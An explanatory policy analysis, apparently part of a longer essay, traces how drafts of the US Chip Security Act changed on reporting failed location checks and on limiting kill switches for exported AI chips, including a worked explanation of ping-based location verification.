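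Neither bill ordered chips to stop working. Both gave the Commerce Department a year to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these methods appropriate, the department would have had to require them within two more years. A kill switch could therefore have become mandatory about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress.

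The kill-switch language appeared within two months, in a 15 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which said that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a kill switch. The draft also extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year and let exporters use methods such as on-site inventories. In late August Huizenga proposed adding the bill to that year's defence legislation, through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). That version no longer included the studies of modifying smuggled chips and verifying their work. The May bills had aimed to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, but the August version aimed mainly to detect diversion, the movement of chips to users or places that their licences don't cover.

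Congress didn't enact the bill that year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The day before the vote, the advocacy group FDD Action urged the committee's members to support the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026), which described the bill as requiring chipmakers to add technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling.

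The committee changed what would trigger a report. Under the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce had to write a rule requiring a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a "destination of concern", essentially a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The rule had to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before requiring a report.

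In June, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment to the annual defence legislation. His 17 June version still required the report. Eleven days later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) provided that the rule "may include" one.

| Text | Deadline for the first checks | What would trigger a report | Report | Limit on kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
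| Bills of May 2025 | 180 days | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Required | None |
| Drafts of July and August 2025 | One year | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Required | Yes |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | A check that can't rule out diversion | Required | Yes |
| Amendment of 28 June 2026 | One year | A check that can't rule out diversion | Optional | Yes |

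The committee's trigger was stricter than the original. An exporter who has to report only credible information can avoid having to report by not looking for it, and a company that earns money from each sale has some reason not to look. Under the committee's text, a chip that stopped responding would have led to a report, even if nobody knew where it was.

The 28 June amendment kept the stricter trigger but left Commerce to decide whether to require the report. The committee's version was in effect a fail-open check with the report as a compulsory alarm. The alarm matters because, in the earlier office example, failing open became the worse choice once nobody noticed that the IPS was out of the path. Commerce may well require the report, since it would otherwise have to rely on exporters to volunteer their failures or find them itself. It could also use another power in the amendment, which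 lets it record the location and current user of each exported chip and demand the information to do so.

### What the clause on kill switches limits

Under the June amendment, nothing in it may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Nor may the amendment be construed to direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also excludes chips inside the United States.

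The bill's clause on kill switches is a rule of construction, which governs how officials and courts read a law. It means that nobody can argue that the Act obliges Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't stop Nvidia from building one or a customer from asking for one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, therefore goes too far when it claims, in a publication also titled *The Chip Security Act*, that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

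The clause may not stop Commerce from requiring one either. Another item on the list preserves the department's other enforcement powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute. The amendment also calls for a study within two years of possible improvements to the security mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. Commerce may then require those improvements. A future Secretary who wanted chips to shut down in China could argue that the clause limits only what the Act *directs* the department to do, and that requiring a shutdown would be the department's own choice.

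That argument might fail, because accepting it would leave the clause with almost no effect. But companies could struggle to get a court to decide the question, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on judicial review, and the amendment extends that exemption to its own rules. The clause makes a compulsory kill switch much less likely, but it depends on the department's restraint more than the campaigners suggest.

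The security clause also became looser. In 2025 it covered any mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 it covered only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

### A ping with no answer

The June amendment lists several ways to check on a chip. Commerce could accept regular on-site audits, or regular statements from a trustworthy company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, that has kept control of the chips and can account for all of them. It could accept another method that gives significant confidence. Or it could use ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place measures how quickly a chip replies:

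1. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip's firmware signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and records how long the reply took.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. Suppose the chips are in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds over fibre. A signed reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the landmark, so it can't be in China.

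A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a packet from a nearby chip. The owner can add delay but can't shorten the travel time, so cheating can only make a chip look farther away than it is. This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip runs elsewhere.

Sometimes the server gets no reply. The chip may be broken or switched off, a firewall may be blocking the server, a technician may have installed faulty firmware, or a smuggler may have unplugged the chip and put it on a plane. The server can't tell these cases apart. The chip keeps working as long as it has power, because its operation doesn't depend on the server's result. A ping-based check therefore always fails open, like a passive sensor that receives a copy of network traffic.

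The June amendment therefore needs a way to separate faults from smuggling, and the reasonable time it allows for verification or repair provides one. The number of innocent chips reported depends on how long that time is. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips abroad and 1% of them are silent at any time for innocent reasons. Each silence lasts three days on average and has the same chance of ending each day, however long it has already lasted. The table shows how many innocent chips would lead to a report, and how many would sit idle if the check stopped them instead. Each chip earns $2 an hour, as in the earlier examples.

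| Time allowed before a report or a stop | Innocent chips reported | Innocent chips idle, if the check stopped them | Yearly cost of the idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 a day | 1,000 | $17.5 million |
| 7 days | 32 a day | 97 | $1.7 million |
| 14 days | 3 a day | 9 | $165,000 |
| 30 days | One every two months | Almost none | About $800 |

Stopping chips as soon as they go silent would cost the company 1% of its fleet's earnings, about the level that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would find burdensome. Waiting two weeks first would reduce the cost to less than 0.01%. Scattered faults alone are therefore a weak reason to reject a kill switch that waits long enough.

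The figures leave out faults that affect every chip at once. If the landmark servers failed for longer than the time allowed, a kill switch would stop all 100,000 chips and cost the company $4.8 million a day. A report-only check would produce 100,000 useless reports but leave the chips running. The table also makes both systems look better than they are, because chips in storage can go months without checking in. The operator would have to register them as switched off, and a smuggler could falsely register smuggled chips the same way.

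A smuggler could fly a crate of chips almost anywhere in the two weeks allowed, and the report that follows doesn't stop them. The staff can repair the office's IPS when an alarm shows that it has failed, but Commerce can't repair a location check on a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre, so the owner could keep using the chip for years.

The report is more useful against the people who moved the chips. Suppose a dealer sends 1,000 smuggled chips a month for five months, and the first batch leads to a report after 14 days. If officials act in the 16 days before the next shipment, they can stop the other 4,000. If the dealer sends all 5,000 at once, the report helps only with prosecution and future licensing decisions. A kill switch would also work after a single large shipment, but the sponsors gave up the chance of one when they dropped the study of modifying smuggled chips.

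On-site audits have a different weakness. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which needn't be unannounced, so the operator may have time to move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. But audits would suit a data centre with no outside connection, where a chip would never answer a ping.

### Who wanted what

The bill's sponsors justify it by pointing to chip smuggling. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga, quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, presented the bill as a way to spread the best existing security practices. The May 2025 bills also offered sellers a possible benefit,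 stating that better checks could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries.

Nvidia objected most prominently to kill switches. In August 2025 it published a post titled "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that it wants none of these things either, and that it supports the bill partly because of the clause limiting them. No version of the bill had required a kill switch, and the July draft already contained that clause, so Nvidia and the bill's supporters disagreed less about kill switches than their slogans suggested, though they still disagreed about tracking.

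The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made a broader objection to the bill as introduced, warning that the security mechanisms could themselves create weaknesses. It interpreted the bill's study of chip modifications as covering both kill switches and deliberate slowdowns. The concern also applies to location checks, because attackers can probe any firmware that answers outside messages. The May 2025 bills already required Commerce to analyse whether further mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities, and the later texts directed it to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risk as well as protecting confidentiality.

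Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also called chip tracking untested and possibly technically infeasible. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, produced the longer deadlines, but offers no evidence for this. The assumption is plausible, because the bill's text changed to the industry's advantage on several other points. The June amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness.

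China, the target of the export controls, also objected. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, Beijing has since repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology.

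### How much of this was about uptime?

Few of these arguments concern accidental downtime, the reason network operators buy bypass switches. The doubts about feasibility come closest, because an unreliable location check would raise false alarms, but those would take up staff time without stopping a chip.

Nvidia and the Chinese regulator both warned, for opposite reasons, that somebody might use a hidden control to interfere with chips that customers depend on. This is partly an argument about availability, and it resembles the problem that anyone with a slow connection can crash an IPS that fails closed. The 14-day delay in the example above would do little to prevent a deliberate shutdown, because an attacker who controlled the switch wouldn't have to wait.

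Concerns about sales and trust overlap here with concerns about uptime. The companies that would lose computing time if their chips stopped are mostly foreign data-centre operators, who are not represented in Congress. Their losses would hurt Nvidia only if they bought fewer chips or switched suppliers. Lawmakers would therefore hear about the operators' availability concerns mainly as a warning about lost exports.

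The clause on kill switches was in the draft of 15 July 2025, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia and three weeks before Nvidia's post, so neither event can explain it. Company lobbyists or the sponsors' own advisers could have raised the same points earlier in private. The other items added with the clause concern hardware redesign, the factories that make chips for other companies, and chips not sold for AI data centres. Together, all these items look like a list of manufacturers' objections, of which reliability was one.

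Concern for sales, trust and security was probably the main reason for the changes between drafts. Fear of deliberate shutdown contributed to each of these concerns, and accidental downtime mattered much less. This is an inference, because the drafts include no reasons for the changes. The provision that most clearly allows for accidents is in the committee's text, which gave time to verify or repair a failed check but still required a report afterwards.

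The result is still what an operator worried about uptime would choose. An exported chip will keep running when its check fails, and its owner loses nothing. The owner may also gain, since a smuggled chip is more useful when nobody knows where it is. The bill accepts the risk that owners will break the check on purpose and relies on penalties to deter them.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. In November the Korea Times reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it, but that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it or the two other export-control bills. On 3 December, according to Eastland, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put all three into the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president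 had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so the package was likely to become law.

The limit on kill switches probably survived, but Congress had not yet released the final text. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" but didn't specify which earlier version they were comparing, and the Senate bill of May 2025 had no such limit. Eastland describes the final measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". That fits the later House texts, which allow inventories, better than the original Senate bill, which required location verification. The limit had also appeared in every later House version with public wording, and nobody in the reported negotiations was asking to remove it.

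If the June timetable also survived and the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to require the first checks by December 2027. Its study of improvements would be due a year later, and any compulsory improvements might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman considers these deadlines far too late and wants the department to act well before them.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although Nvidia's customers are easier to monitor than a smuggler who has a strong reason to remove the software. Commerce could still ask what Nvidia does when the software stops reporting, because the bill leaves that question to the department's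 rule.
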